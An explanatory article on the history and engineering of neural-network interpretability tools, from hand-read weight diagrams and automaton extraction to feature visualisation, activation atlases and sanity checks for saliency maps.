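# Practical tools for interpreting neural networks: their history and engineering lessons

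## What do these tools do, and where did they begin?

Interpretability tools are methods, often implemented in software, for finding out what happens inside a trained neural network. Engineers design how a network learns, but the solution it learns is a large set of unlabelled numbers that they do not write themselves. Researchers have tried to interpret such numbers since the 1980s. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 300 works, defines an interpretability method as any process that characterises a system's computations in terms a human can understand. This definition covers both a diagram on paper and a program that sorts through millions of features.

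### A network small enough to read

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the results to a constant called the bias. It then passes the total through a fixed curve to get its output, called its activation. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) used the curve y = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any total x into a number between 0 and 1.

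The network has six inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden neurons (neurons that are neither input nor output), and one output neuron. The output should come on when the six inputs read the same forwards and backwards. After training, the weights from the inputs to the first hidden neuron were 14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6 and −14.2. Weights at mirror positions cancel, so the symmetric input 101101 gives a total of 14.2 + 7.2 − 7.2 − 14.2 = 0. Because the neuron has a negative bias, a total of zero leaves it off. The second hidden neuron has nearly the same weights with the signs reversed, so it stays off too, and the output neuron, which has a positive bias, comes on. The asymmetric input 100000 gives the first hidden neuron a total of 14.2, so it comes on and suppresses the output. The sizes 3.6, 7.2 and 14.2 are roughly in the ratio 1:2:4, which ensures that no asymmetric input adds up to zero.

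The network learned these weights by starting from small random values and going through all 64 possible inputs 1,425 times. After each sweep, the program computed the gradient, which is the rate at which the total error would change if each weight increased slightly. It then moved each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) notes that the backward pass, which computes the gradient, takes about as much computation as running the network forwards. Many interpretability tools use the same backward pass to compute how an output would change with an input or an activation, rather than how the error would change with a weight.

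The output neuron's total, before it goes through the curve, is called a logit, which is a raw score for an answer. A network that chooses among many answers has one logit for each, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

### Image networks and transformers

InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, is an image classifier that Google researchers published in 2014, and it became a popular subject of interpretability research. It sorts photographs into 1,000 categories and outputs one logit for each. Most of its layers are convolutional, which means they apply the same small sets of weights at every position of the image. Each set detects one pattern and is called a channel. On a 14 by 14 grid, a channel outputs 196 activations, which form a coarse map of where its pattern occurs. Räuker and colleagues call each element of this map a neuron, as is common,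 but other writers use the word for the whole channel.

Most current language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model keeps a running list of numbers for each token's position. This list is the residual stream. Each layer reads from it and adds to it, in two steps. Attention heads move information between positions. At each position a head computes a "query", compares it with a "key" from every position it can look at, turns the match scores into proportions that add up to one, and writes a mixture of information from those positions into the stream. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each position separately. It is a small network of the kind described above, with one wide layer of neurons between two sets of weights. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, slightly simplified,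 a layer turns the stream h into a new stream like this:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

Because both steps are additions, the final stream equals the token's starting numbers plus everything the heads and MLPs added. The model converts that sum into one logit for each token that might come next. An analyst can therefore split a logit into contributions from each component. The formula leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalisation, and the split works only if the analyst holds the scaling factor fixed.

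Researchers search a network's activations for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents. Sometimes a single neuron carries a feature, but often a direction does, meaning a particular pattern of activation across many neurons. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things, so any one label for it is wrong or incomplete. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, report that attention heads have the same problem, and that some representations in language models may span several layers. One explanation for polysemantic neurons is that networks represent more features than they have neurons. Barez and colleagues still treat this as a hypothesis, since polysemantic neurons can also arise when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

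They also say that a feature should do more than line up with a concept. Turning it up or down should change the model's behaviour to match. A circuit is a set of features or components, and the connections between them, that together carry out an identifiable computation. The whole symmetry network is one circuit. In a large model, a circuit is only a small part of the model, and finding one doesn't show whether other parts contribute to the same behaviour.

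### What a tool can answer

Some tools help identify what a part of a network responds to. The analyst searches a dataset for inputs that activate the part strongly, or uses optimisation to create one, a method called feature visualisation. The symmetry network has only 64 possible inputs, so the analyst can try them all. Its first hidden neuron activates for 28 of them, all asymmetric. A large network has too many possible inputs to try them all, and Räuker and colleagues point out that a dataset search can find only what the dataset contains.

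Attribution tools address what a particular output depended on. For example, the network correctly rejects the input 100000, and that output depends on the first digit, because changing it to 0 would make the string symmetric. Yet the gradient for that digit is close to zero. The hidden neuron's total input is 14.2, which is on the flat end of its curve, where a slight change to any input barely moves the activation. A gradient-based explanation is only as accurate as the straight-line approximation it relies on, and it does not by itself establish a cause.

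To find causes, the analyst has to change part of the network and observe the effect. Ablation does this by removing a component's contribution. Holding the first hidden neuron at zero makes the network accept 100000 as symmetric, along with the other 27 inputs that normally turn that neuron on. The network still rejects 000001, because the second hidden neuron handles that case. Removing both neurons makes it accept every input. The effect of removing one part therefore depends on which other parts are still working. In a large network with many overlapping parts, this makes ablation results harder to interpret than they look.

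Sharkey and colleagues connect these methods to two motives. Attribution methods multiplied as people asked why a model had made a particular decision. In mechanistic interpretability, the branch that studies internal computation, researchers ask how a model solves a whole class of problems. Sharkey and colleagues describe this second task as reverse engineering, which involves taking the network apart, proposing what each part does, and then testing the proposal. Early researchers put most of their effort into the second step.

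### Reading networks by hand

Hinton's 1986 network learned two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. It received a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has aunt", and had to turn on the neurons for the right relatives among its 24 output neurons. Each person had a separate input neuron, so the input didn't show which people shared a generation or nationality. Information about the person had to pass through six hidden neurons.

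To find out what those six neurons had learned, Hinton drew their weights and read the drawing by eye. White rectangles stood for positive weights and black ones for negative weights, with the area showing the size. He placed each Italian directly beneath their English counterpart, which made it easy to see that most of the neurons had similar weights for counterparts. One neuron mainly separated the English from the Italians. Another encoded generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation, and another encoded the branch of the family. None encoded sex, which Hinton thought was probably because each of the twelve relationship words already determines the sex of the answer.

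Hinton also changed the training to make the weights easier to read. After every update the program shrank all weights by 0.2%, so that only weights that kept reducing the error stayed large. Without this "weight decay" the network reached negligible error in 573 sweeps, but Hinton ran the version with it for 1,500. This is an early case of a designer accepting longer training to get a more readable network. One side effect was that two neurons sometimes split a job, each with weights half the size. Hinton's evidence for the labels was the drawing and a small test of generalisation. He kept four family facts out of training, and the network got all four right in one run and three in another. He did not report removing the generation neuron to see which answers failed.

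Reading weights one neuron at a time works when neurons match ideas that a person would name. Jeffrey Elman, a researcher at the University of California, San Diego, saw in 1991 that this was not guaranteed. His recurrent network took in a sentence one word at a time and fed its hidden activations back in with the next word, so the hidden layer held a memory of the sentence so far. The network had 70 neurons in its main hidden layer and learned to predict the next word in sentences from a small artificial grammar, such as "boys who mary chases feed cats".

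Elman turned to principal component analysis, which rotates the axes of a set of points so that the first new axis follows the direction of greatest variation, the second follows the greatest remaining variation, and so on. Here, each point was the list of 70 activations after a word. He froze the weights, ran chosen sentences through the network and plotted the path of the hidden state along one or two of the new axes, then looked for axes that separated the sentences. Along the second axis, the paths of "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy" stayed apart until the main verb and then met, so the state recorded whether the subject was singular or plural until the verb had agreed with it. Axes 1 and 3 separated verbs that require an object from verbs that cannot take one. On axes 1 and 11, a clause inside another clause appeared as a shifted copy of the basic path.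 This encoding degraded after about three levels of embedding.

The analysis ranks axes by how much the activations vary along them, but the network's output may depend heavily on an axis with little variation. A person therefore still has to search for useful axes, such as the one that ranked eleventh. Elman warned that the method is linear and might give an incomplete picture. He also noticed that the network represented successive relative clauses differently even where its task didn't require it to. A hidden state can evidently hold information that doesn't affect the output, and a plot of the states cannot show which information does.

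In the same years, other researchers converted the hidden states of recurrent networks into finite-state automata. A finite-state automaton has a fixed list of states and a rule for which state each incoming symbol leads to. For example, an automaton needs only four states to recognise strings of 0s and 1s that never contain three 0s in a row. Three states record whether the string so far ends in zero, one or two 0s, and the fourth records that it has already contained three in a row. Giles, Miller and colleagues showed in the early 1990s that they could extract the grammar a network had learned, both during training and afterwards, without knowing that grammar in advance.

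*Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996) describes how to extract an automaton from a trained network. Omlin and Giles trained a network with four recurrent neurons on the three-0s rule, plotted the activations in pairs, and saw that they formed clusters. They hypothesized that the clusters correspond to the automaton's states. Their program divides each neuron's range into q equal intervals, which splits the space of N neurons into q^N cells. It feeds the network strings, shortest first, and records which cell each symbol leads to. A new cell becomes a new state, while a return to a known cell adds only a transition. A standard algorithm then merges equivalent states.

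Choosing q, the number of intervals per neuron, was almost the only step left to do by hand. Different values of q can yield different automata from the same network, and several of these may fit all the training strings. Omlin and Giles aimed for the smallest q whose automaton explained the training data. *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) says the main obstacle to scaling is that the number of cells rises exponentially with the number of neurons. With three intervals per neuron, eight neurons give 6,561 cells, and the 70 in Elman's network would give more than 10^33. The search stays feasible only because a trained network visits few of these cells.

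Anyone can run an automaton on new strings and compare its answers with the network's, which is a large advantage over a labelled drawing. But an exact automaton can disagree with the network on the strings the network gets wrong, because it doesn't share the network's instability. In another experiment by Omlin and Giles, networks trained on 1,000 strings misclassified 0.84% of strings of up to 15 symbols and 4.61% of random strings of 100 symbols, as their internal states became less stable over long inputs. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, recovered faithful automata for every language in a standard test set. They found that extraction worked better when training continued after the network had already reached perfect accuracy, because the extra training compressed its internal states.

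AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier, had far too many weights to draw. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus published ways to visualise what its convolutional filters had learned. Barez and colleagues recount that Zeiler and Fergus saw early layers detecting edges and deeper layers responding to increasingly complex patterns. Andrej Karpathy and colleagues did something similar in 2015 for recurrent networks trained on text, and Jiwei Li and colleagues followed in 2016. By inspecting neurons one at a time, these researchers found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets, line length or negation, though nobody had trained the networks to track these things. The findings were qualitative, so they showed that some neurons are easy to describe but not how many.

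Researchers studying image models and those studying language models long worked separately, even when their questions and techniques were similar. Many of them later came together under the name mechanistic interpretability. In 2017, articles in the online journal *Distill* developed feature visualisation, which creates images showing what part of a network responds to. In 2020, the circuits programme began tracing how weights combine such features into computations, and by 2022 researchers were describing circuits in language models. In 2023 and 2024, researchers used sparse autoencoders to split language models' activations into learned features, eventually millions of them. In 2025, researchers used attribution graphs to trace individual outputs back through similar features.

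## How can a picture show what part of an image network responds to?

In feature visualisation, a program adjusts an image until a chosen part of a trained network activates strongly. The network's weights stay fixed, unlike in training, where the program adjusts the weights and leaves the images unchanged.

The program usually begins with an image of random noise. It runs the image through the network and uses the backward pass to compute the gradient of the chosen activation with respect to every red, green and blue value in the image. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, this gradient contains 150,528 numbers. The program adds a small multiple of the gradient to the image and repeats the process with the new image. If this works, a pattern emerges from the noise, and a person tries to work out what it depicts.

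Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced this procedure under the name activation maximisation. They wrote the problem as

x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here x is the image, and h(x) is the total that the neuron computes before it applies its activation function. ‖x‖ is the size of the image, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values, and ρ is a fixed number. Without the limit on size, the program could raise the activation forever by increasing the contrast, because doubling every pixel value doubles the weighted sum that a first-layer neuron computes. Erhan and colleagues therefore rescaled the image after each step to the average size of the images in their dataset.

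Their networks had three hidden layers and were trained on either 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits or 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural photographs. For each neuron, they ran the procedure from nine random starting images. Most runs produced roughly the same pattern, which surprised them because a neuron deep in a network could easily have many separate peaks in its response. They also tested each finished pattern on the other neurons and found that it mostly activated the neuron it was made for. Some third-layer patterns from the digit networks looked like distorted digits, and some neurons in the photograph networks detected corners.

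The pictures also showed that the weights alone could be misleading. In one case, the first-layer weights looked so poor that Erhan and colleagues might have dismissed the network as a bad model of photographs, but the pictures for its second layer contained clear edges and gratings. On patches of 20 by 20 pixels, however, the procedure no longer settled on a single pattern for each neuron. Erhan and colleagues suspected that it had worked on the smaller images because those were simple, and they expected convolutional networks to make it usable on larger ones.

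### Choosing what to maximise

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes the targets an analyst can choose in a convolutional network, using InceptionV1, whose layers are named from mixed3a (early) to mixed5b (late). The program can maximise one neuron, which is one channel at one position in the image, or a whole channel, by adding up its activations at every position. Most of the paper's pictures come from maximising a whole channel.

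A channel picture fills up with copies of the pattern. A picture for a single neuron has a different drawback, because a viewer can't tell which areas strongly affect the neuron and which hardly matter. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) describes a way round this. Each pixel gets an opacity as well as a colour, and at every step the program lays the image over a new random background. It also multiplies the objective by one minus the average opacity, so making pixels more opaque lowers the objective. Areas that don't affect the neuron should then turn transparent.

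To see what the network associates with an output class, the program can maximise either the class's logit or its probability. Suppose a network has only two classes and both logits are 2, so each class has a probability of 50%. Lowering the second class's logit to −2 raises the first class's probability to 98%, although the evidence for the first class hasn't changed. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that maximising the logit gave better images. This may be because the probability can be raised by lowering other classes' logits, but they also thought softmax might make the optimisation harder.

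In an early use of class pictures, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015, *Inceptionism*) generated images for the class "dumbbell" and got dumbbells with muscular arms attached. They guessed that the network had been trained only on photographs of dumbbells with an arm holding them. Measuring accuracy on similar photographs would not reveal this, because those photographs would include the arm too.

The analyst can also maximize the response of a whole layer, usually measured as the sum of the squares of its activations. The derivative of a² is 2a, so an activation of 3 counts three times as much in the gradient as an activation of 1, and the patterns the layer already detects most strongly grow fastest. Mordvintsev and colleagues started from photographs instead of noise. If a cloud looked slightly like a bird, each step made it look more like one, which strengthened the layer's response and,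 in turn, the next change. Early layers added strokes and simple ornaments, while later layers added whole objects, mostly animals, because most of the training images showed animals.

This technique, called DeepDream, grew out of an attempt to have a network add detail to a real image. Mordvintsev told Artnome (2018) about this origin, and said the network added details he had not expected. Two weeks after the first post, the three released their code in *DeepDream* (2015), so anyone could choose the image, the layer, the number of repetitions and how far to zoom in. DeepDream is a coarse tool. Its images give an idea of how abstract a layer's features are, but they mix the contributions of all the layer's channels. They also depend on the photograph. Horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, and leaves with birds and insects.

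### Noise and its remedies

On a large convolutional network, the plain method raises the activation as intended but fills the image with fine speckle that means nothing to a person. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert connect this speckle with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network give a wrong answer. If the program runs long enough, the image also tends to show some of what the neuron detects in ordinary photographs, but the speckle still dominates.

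They don't fully understand the cause, but they think an important part of it lies in the layers that shrink the image, which move their filters more than one pixel at a time. For example, a filter three pixels wide that moves along a row in steps of two covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 are covered twice, so in the backward pass they receive two contributions to their gradient, while pixels 2, 4 and 6 receive only one. This creates an alternating pattern in the gradient, whatever the neuron detects, and each update adds the pattern to the image.

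All the remedies restrict the image. A weak restriction leaves noise in the picture, while a strong one makes the picture look natural but adds content that may be unrelated to the neuron. The strongest restriction allows only real photographs, which amounts to searching the dataset. That search can't separate the features that activate the neuron from those that merely appear alongside them.

The earliest remedies penalise high frequencies, meaning rapid changes from one pixel to the next. Mordvintsev and colleagues reported in 2015 that an image for "banana" came out badly until they required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs. One method subtracts the image's total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, from the objective. A row of pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 5, while 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 has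 a total variation of 1. Another method blurs the image slightly at every step. Both penalise real edges along with the noise, so the picture for a neuron that responds to fine detail may lack that detail. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image but preserves its edges, reduces this problem a little.

In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues combined several new restrictions and got more recognisable images than earlier versions had. They released the program as open source, along with a second one that shows a network's activations live as the user moves in front of a webcam. They reported that watching the activations respond helped them build intuitions about how the networks work.

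Random transformation also came into use in 2015. Before each step, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image by a small random amount, so only patterns that still activate the neuron after these changes can accumulate. Shifting a checkerboard of one-pixel squares by one pixel swaps light and dark, so the contributions from different shifts tend to cancel, while a broad shape such as an ear hardly changes. Even small transformations work well, particularly with a frequency penalty. But if a neuron depends on exact alignment, such as a detector of very fine lines at one precise angle, the method would favour a blurrier pattern than the one the neuron responds to best.

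A learned prior goes further by using a second network, a generator that has learned to produce realistic images, to draw the picture. The program adjusts the generator's input numbers instead of the pixels. Anh Nguyen and colleagues produced lifelike images this way in 2016. According to Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, learned priors give the most photorealistic results, but it may be unclear which parts of a picture come from the network under study and which from the prior. For example, if a generator can only draw whole dogs, the picture for a neuron that detects floppy ears will show a whole dog.

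### Preconditioning

Mordvintsev also tried altering the gradient instead of the image. In the notebook *DeepDreaming with TensorFlow* (2016), of which izgzhen (2018) posted a copy, he visualises a channel of InceptionV1 with progressively better methods. He reads the channel before the network sets its negative values to zero, because a channel at zero gives no gradient. Plain gradient steps on a grey, slightly noisy image give a rough pattern. Next he starts with a small image, enlarges it by a factor of 1.4 and continues, so that broad shapes form before details. The result still contains mostly high frequencies, so he splits the gradient into bands from coarse to fine and rescales each band to the same strength. Blurring would also suppress the high frequencies, but the broad shapes would then need more steps to form. With the rescaled gradient, ten steps at each of three sizes give a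 smooth image in a few seconds on a graphics processor.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert recognised this as a form of preconditioning, a standard technique in optimisation. The program pursues the same objective but takes its steps in different coordinates. An image of only two pixels is enough to show the effect. Suppose the gradient is (3, 1), so that a plain step raises the first pixel by 3 and the second by 1. This step is the sum of two parts:

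(3, 1) = (2, 2) + (1, −1)

The first part brightens both pixels equally, and the second increases the difference between them. Now let the program store the image as a sum and a difference, and let it divide the stored difference by 4 whenever it draws the image. A change in the stored difference then has only a quarter of its former effect on the pixels, so its gradient is a quarter as large and the program changes it by a quarter as much. When the program draws the image, it divides that smaller change by 4 again. The difference part of the step therefore shrinks by a factor of 16:

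(2, 2) + (1/16, −1/16) ≈ (2.06, 1.94)

The new step still raises the activation, by about 2.87 for each unit of distance moved, compared with 3.16 for the original step. But it changes the two pixels almost equally, while the original step changed one three times as much as the other. A gradient that consists only of a difference between the two pixels, such as (1, −1), also shrinks by a factor of 16 but does not vanish, so the fine pattern will still form if the gradient points the same way for long enough. A frequency penalty, by contrast, continues to count against the pattern however strongly the neuron responds to it.

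The sum and the difference are the two Fourier components of a two-pixel image. A full image is also a sum of waves, some spanning the whole picture and others alternating from pixel to pixel. The program stores the strength of each wave and scales the fine ones down, roughly to match photographs, in which most of the variation is coarse. Colours need separate treatment because the red, green and blue values of a photograph tend to rise and fall together. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert measured these correlations in the training images and used them to define new colour coordinates that vary independently. Both changes are now ordinary settings, and Lucent, a version of their software for the PyTorch framework, applies them by default.

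It is unclear whether preconditioning only speeds up the search or also changes its result. Plain gradient steps keep improving the picture the longer they run, which suggests that they might eventually reach the same result. But preconditioning seems to reduce high-frequency patterns even without any other restrictions. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* offers a reason why the results could differ. There are usually many images at which no small change raises the activation, and changing the coordinates changes how many starting points lead to each one. The final picture can therefore depend on the choice of coordinates as well as on the neuron.

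The settings that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published show how many such choices there are. They ran 2,560 steps in the new Fourier and colour coordinates with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each coordinate, at a learning rate (the overall step size) of 0.05. At each step the program transformed the image in this order:

- pad the image by 16 pixels;
- shift it by up to 16 pixels;
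- multiply its size by 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05, chosen at random;
- rotate it by a random whole number of degrees from −5 to 5;
- shift it again by up to 8 pixels;
- crop the padding.

These settings also interact. Adam adjusts for the usual size of each coordinate's gradient, so in the two-pixel example it roughly cancels one of the two divisions by 4, and the difference shrinks by a factor of about 4 instead of 16. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert acknowledge that such interactions make it hard to compare methods fairly. A fair comparison of two neurons' pictures requires at least that both be made with the same settings.

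### Several pictures of one neuron

A clean picture can still mislead by showing only one of the things a neuron responds to. Optimisation normally returns a single extreme example, whereas a dataset contains varied ones, including images that activate the neuron only moderately. Nguyen and colleagues tried to get variety by starting the optimisation from different photographs, with limited success. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert instead make several pictures at once and add a diversity term to the objective that rewards differences between them.

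To measure how alike two pictures are, they use a Gram matrix, a table that records how strongly each pair of channels activates in the same places. For channels i and j of a chosen layer, the entry is

G_ij = Σ layer[x, y, i] · layer[x, y, j]

where the sum runs over all positions x, y. Because it adds up all positions, the table describes which textures and shapes occur together but not where they are. The program then compares the tables of every pair of pictures by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and 0 when they have nothing in common. If one picture activates only the first of two channels and another activates only the second, the similarity is 0. Two pictures that contain the same textures in a different layout score close to 1. The diversity term is the negative of the sum of these similarities, so raising it pushes the pictures apart.

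The diversity term changed the interpretation of channel 143 in mixed4a. The single picture made without it contained eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested a detector for the top of a dog's head. With the term, some pictures had no eyes and one had edges that curved upwards, but they all had a texture like dog fur. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert checked the fur interpretation against photographs from the dataset and found it broadly correct. One photograph that activated the channel showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled fur, which supports the new label because a dog-head detector shouldn't respond to a spoon.

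Channel 55 in mixed4e is polysemantic, as its diverse pictures showed cats, foxes and cars. A more realistic picture wouldn't help, because the network itself uses the channel for all three. The diversity term, which pushes the pictures to differ, sometimes adds unrelated details such as eyes, and it may divide the examples unnaturally. For example, a channel in mixed5a responds to many kinds of ball, but its pictures don't separate footballs from golf balls or tennis balls as a person would.

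Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) developed a similar method to find which changes to an image leave a neuron's response the same. It searches for a batch of images that all activate the neuron strongly but differ from each other as much as possible. A single picture doesn't show which of its details are optional.

Mixed neurons, such as the one that responded to cats, foxes and cars, led Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert to look at combinations. A program can make a picture for any direction across a layer's channels, as well as for a single channel. Adding a channel for "black and white" to one for "mosaic" gave a black-and-white mosaic. Pictures of random directions often looked meaningful too, though less often than pictures of single channels. The three researchers had almost no idea how to choose directions to study.

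### Putting the pictures together

One approach uses the combinations of activations that occur when the network processes a real photograph. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) treats a layer's activations on a photograph as a block of numbers with two dimensions for position and one for channel. It cuts up this block in different ways and illustrates the pieces with feature visualisation.

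The semantic dictionary of Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues lists channels by how strongly they activate at one position and shows each channel's picture beside its activation. For a photograph of a Labrador retriever, the pictures may suggest "floppy ear", "dog snout" or "fur". The researchers prefer pictures to words because words lose distinctions. InceptionV1 has several channels for floppy ears that seem to respond to slightly different lengths, degrees of droop and surroundings, and a single label would merge them.

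An activation grid covers the whole photograph. The program makes a small picture for the entire combination of activations at each position, so a 14 by 14 layer yields 196 pictures, arranged to match the photograph. Each cell's area shows how strong the activations are. Grids from several layers, placed side by side, show edges in the early layers and shapes and parts of objects in later ones.

These displays show what the network detected but not how much each detection affected its output. To estimate that effect, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues multiplied each activation by the gradient of a class logit with respect to it. If a channel has an activation of 4 and the logit rises by 0.5 for each unit of activation, the channel's estimated contribution is 2. The user can hover over a channel to see where in the photograph it was active and which classes it supported, or click on it to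 see which channels in the layer below contributed to it. This lets the user check whether a floppy ear at a certain place supported the answer "Labrador retriever", whereas an ordinary saliency map only marks pixels. The researchers acknowledged evidence that many attribution methods were unreliable and trusted their own most between adjacent layers, where its straight-line approximation is close to exact.

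A more immediate problem was that a layer has hundreds of channels and tens of thousands of neurons, so checking all the minor contributions to one answer would take a person hours. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues therefore sorted the neurons into groups with non-negative matrix factorisation. This method arranges the activations in a table with a row for each position and a column for each channel, then approximates the table as the product of two smaller ones. One records how strongly each group is present at each position, and the other records which channels make up each group. For a layer with 196 positions and 512 channels, six groups reduce 100,352 numbers to 4,248. No entry can be negative, so groups cannot cancel each other out. In the researchers' experience, this made the groups less efficient as a summary but easier to understand.

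The user can factorise the activations to get groups that describe what the network detected, or the attributions to get groups that describe what caused the answer. Either way, the summary loses information. The program also has to compute new groups for each photograph, so they can't serve as a general list of what a layer represents.

### The Activation Atlas

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) built an overview of a whole layer from one million images in InceptionV1's training data. They ran each image through the network and recorded the layer's activations at one random position away from the edges, which gave a million lists of up to about 512 numbers each. The program UMAP then arranged these lists as points on a flat map so that similar lists mostly lie close together. The researchers drew a grid over the map, averaged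 the lists within each cell, and made a picture for each average. They also labelled each cell with the class it supports most, which they estimated by multiplying activation and gradient as before.

The usual way to match an image's activations h to a target direction v is to maximise their dot product, h · v, which grows when h points more nearly along v but also when h gets larger. An h pointing 60 degrees away from v has the same dot product as an h half its size pointing exactly along v. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues changed this objective by multiplying the dot product by a power of the cosine of the angle between h and v. The cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5, so even the first power halves the score of the misaligned h and leaves the score of the aligned one unchanged.

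In the atlas of the middle layer mixed4c, animal heads, fur and legs lie near one another, followed by ground, beaches and water. Text and people have their own regions, although few of the network's classes refer to people. The cells showing people mostly support classes for things people use or wear, such as "hammer", "flute" or "bow tie". The people in these pictures have fairly uniform skin colour, which Carter, Armstrong and colleagues suspect reflects the training photographs. Some concepts combine in later layers. Sand and water are separate in mixed4c, where each supports the class "sandbar", but they appear together in a single picture in mixed5b. Several concepts can also support one class within a layer. In mixed4d, the parts that support "fireboat" show windows, cranes and water. The windows support "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat", but the water helps to tell the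 two classes apart.

The map has several weaknesses as evidence. It contains only combinations that occurred in the sample, though 100,000 activations were often enough in place of a million. The grid size is somewhat arbitrary, and a poor choice can hide important features through averaging. An average may also be unlike anything the network produces for a real image. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues tried grouping the activations with standard clustering algorithms, which should have avoided this, but judged the resulting pictures harder to interpret. Changing UMAP's settings can change the arrangement, and similar features land in unrelated places on the maps of different layers. The maps of two slightly different models are not comparable either, so the atlas is little help to an engineer who wants to know what a change to a model did. Computing an atlas takes between several minutes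 and several hours.

The atlas was more useful for comparing two classes within the same model. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues took the pictures that contributed to "snorkel" or "scuba diver" and arranged them by which class they favoured. The scuba side included something round, shiny and metallic that also strongly supported "steam locomotive". The network appeared to use its locomotive detectors to identify air tanks. When they compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", one picture on the shark side resembled a baseball. A single detector seemed to respond both to the red stitching on a ball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth.

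This gave them a prediction to test. They pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's top answer changed to "great white shark". When they enlarged the ball, the answer became "baseball". They also added noodles to a frying pan to make the network answer "wok". This worked less well, as they might have expected, because the noodles were nearer the middle of that comparison.

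They then tried ten such patches, each on 1,000 training photographs of the relevant class, and compared them with patches of random noise to check that the effect didn't come from covering part of the original object. The patches changed the network's answer to the intended class in about 40% of images, or about half when the researchers chose the best corner and size for each image. Patches that a computer optimises directly against a network are far more reliable. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues also tested only one model, and many of their comparisons yielded no useful patch. But people designed these patches after looking at the pictures, and beforehand they had no reason to expect a baseball to change the network's answer from whale to shark.

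## How far can the pictures and heatmaps be trusted?

A saliency map, usually drawn as a heatmap, marks the parts of a single image that mattered most for one output of a network. Feature visualisation instead shows what a neuron or channel responds to in general. Both kinds of image are easy to believe, and for years researchers chose between methods largely by how good the results looked.

The simplest saliency map is a gradient. For an image x and the logit S(x) of one class, the program computes

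E(x) = ∂S/∂x

A gradient heatmap displays the same kind of gradient that feature visualisation adds to the image. Pixels with large gradient values appear bright. Some versions ignore the sign, while others use two colours to separate the pixels that support the class from those that count against it.

Gradient maps tend to be speckled, and they miss inputs that have pushed a neuron onto the flat end of its curve, as happened with the first digit in the symmetry network. Researchers developed many variants to fix these problems. Integrated gradients, for example, starts from a blank image, fades in the photograph and adds up the gradients along the way, so the sum includes the steep part of the curve. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients during the backward pass at each ReLU, the activation function that outputs zero for a negative total and leaves a positive one unchanged.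 This gives much cleaner maps.

### Maps of a scrambled network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether maps meant to explain a network depend on that network, which is a minimal requirement. In their first test, they replaced the learned weights with random ones in stages, from the output down, and compared the map at each stage with the original. This took 17 stages for Inception v3, a later relative of InceptionV1. They also randomised single layers, leaving the others intact.

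The second test used new networks trained on shuffled labels until they got more than 95% of those labels right. A network can do this only by memorising, and it does no better than guessing on new images. If its map is the same as that of a network trained on the correct labels, the map can't be explaining a relationship between images and labels, because the network hasn't learned one. The networks in this test were small and trained on handwritten digits or pictures of clothing.

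| Method | How it makes the map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Takes the gradient of the logit at each pixel | Passes: the map changes |
| GradCAM | Weights the channels of the last convolutional layer by their average gradients, adds them up and keeps the positive part | Passes: the map changes |
| SmoothGrad | Averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image | Changes when the labels are random |
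| Gradient × input | Multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value | Mixed: the signs change but the object stays visible |
| Integrated gradients | Adds up gradients as the image fades in, then multiplies by the difference from the blank image | Mixed: the signs change but the object stays visible |
| Guided backpropagation | Discards negative gradients at each ReLU | Fails: still marks the object |
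| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies the GradCAM map by the guided backpropagation map | Fails the weight test: no visible change |

The mixed results depend on how the user looks at the map. In the integrated gradients map of a bird, the bird was still recognisable after several blocks of the network had been randomised. The rank correlation between the old and new maps, which measures how similarly they rank the pixels, fell to zero almost at once with the pixel values' signs included, but stayed higher without them. A user who looked only at the map's brightness could mistake the randomised network for the trained one.

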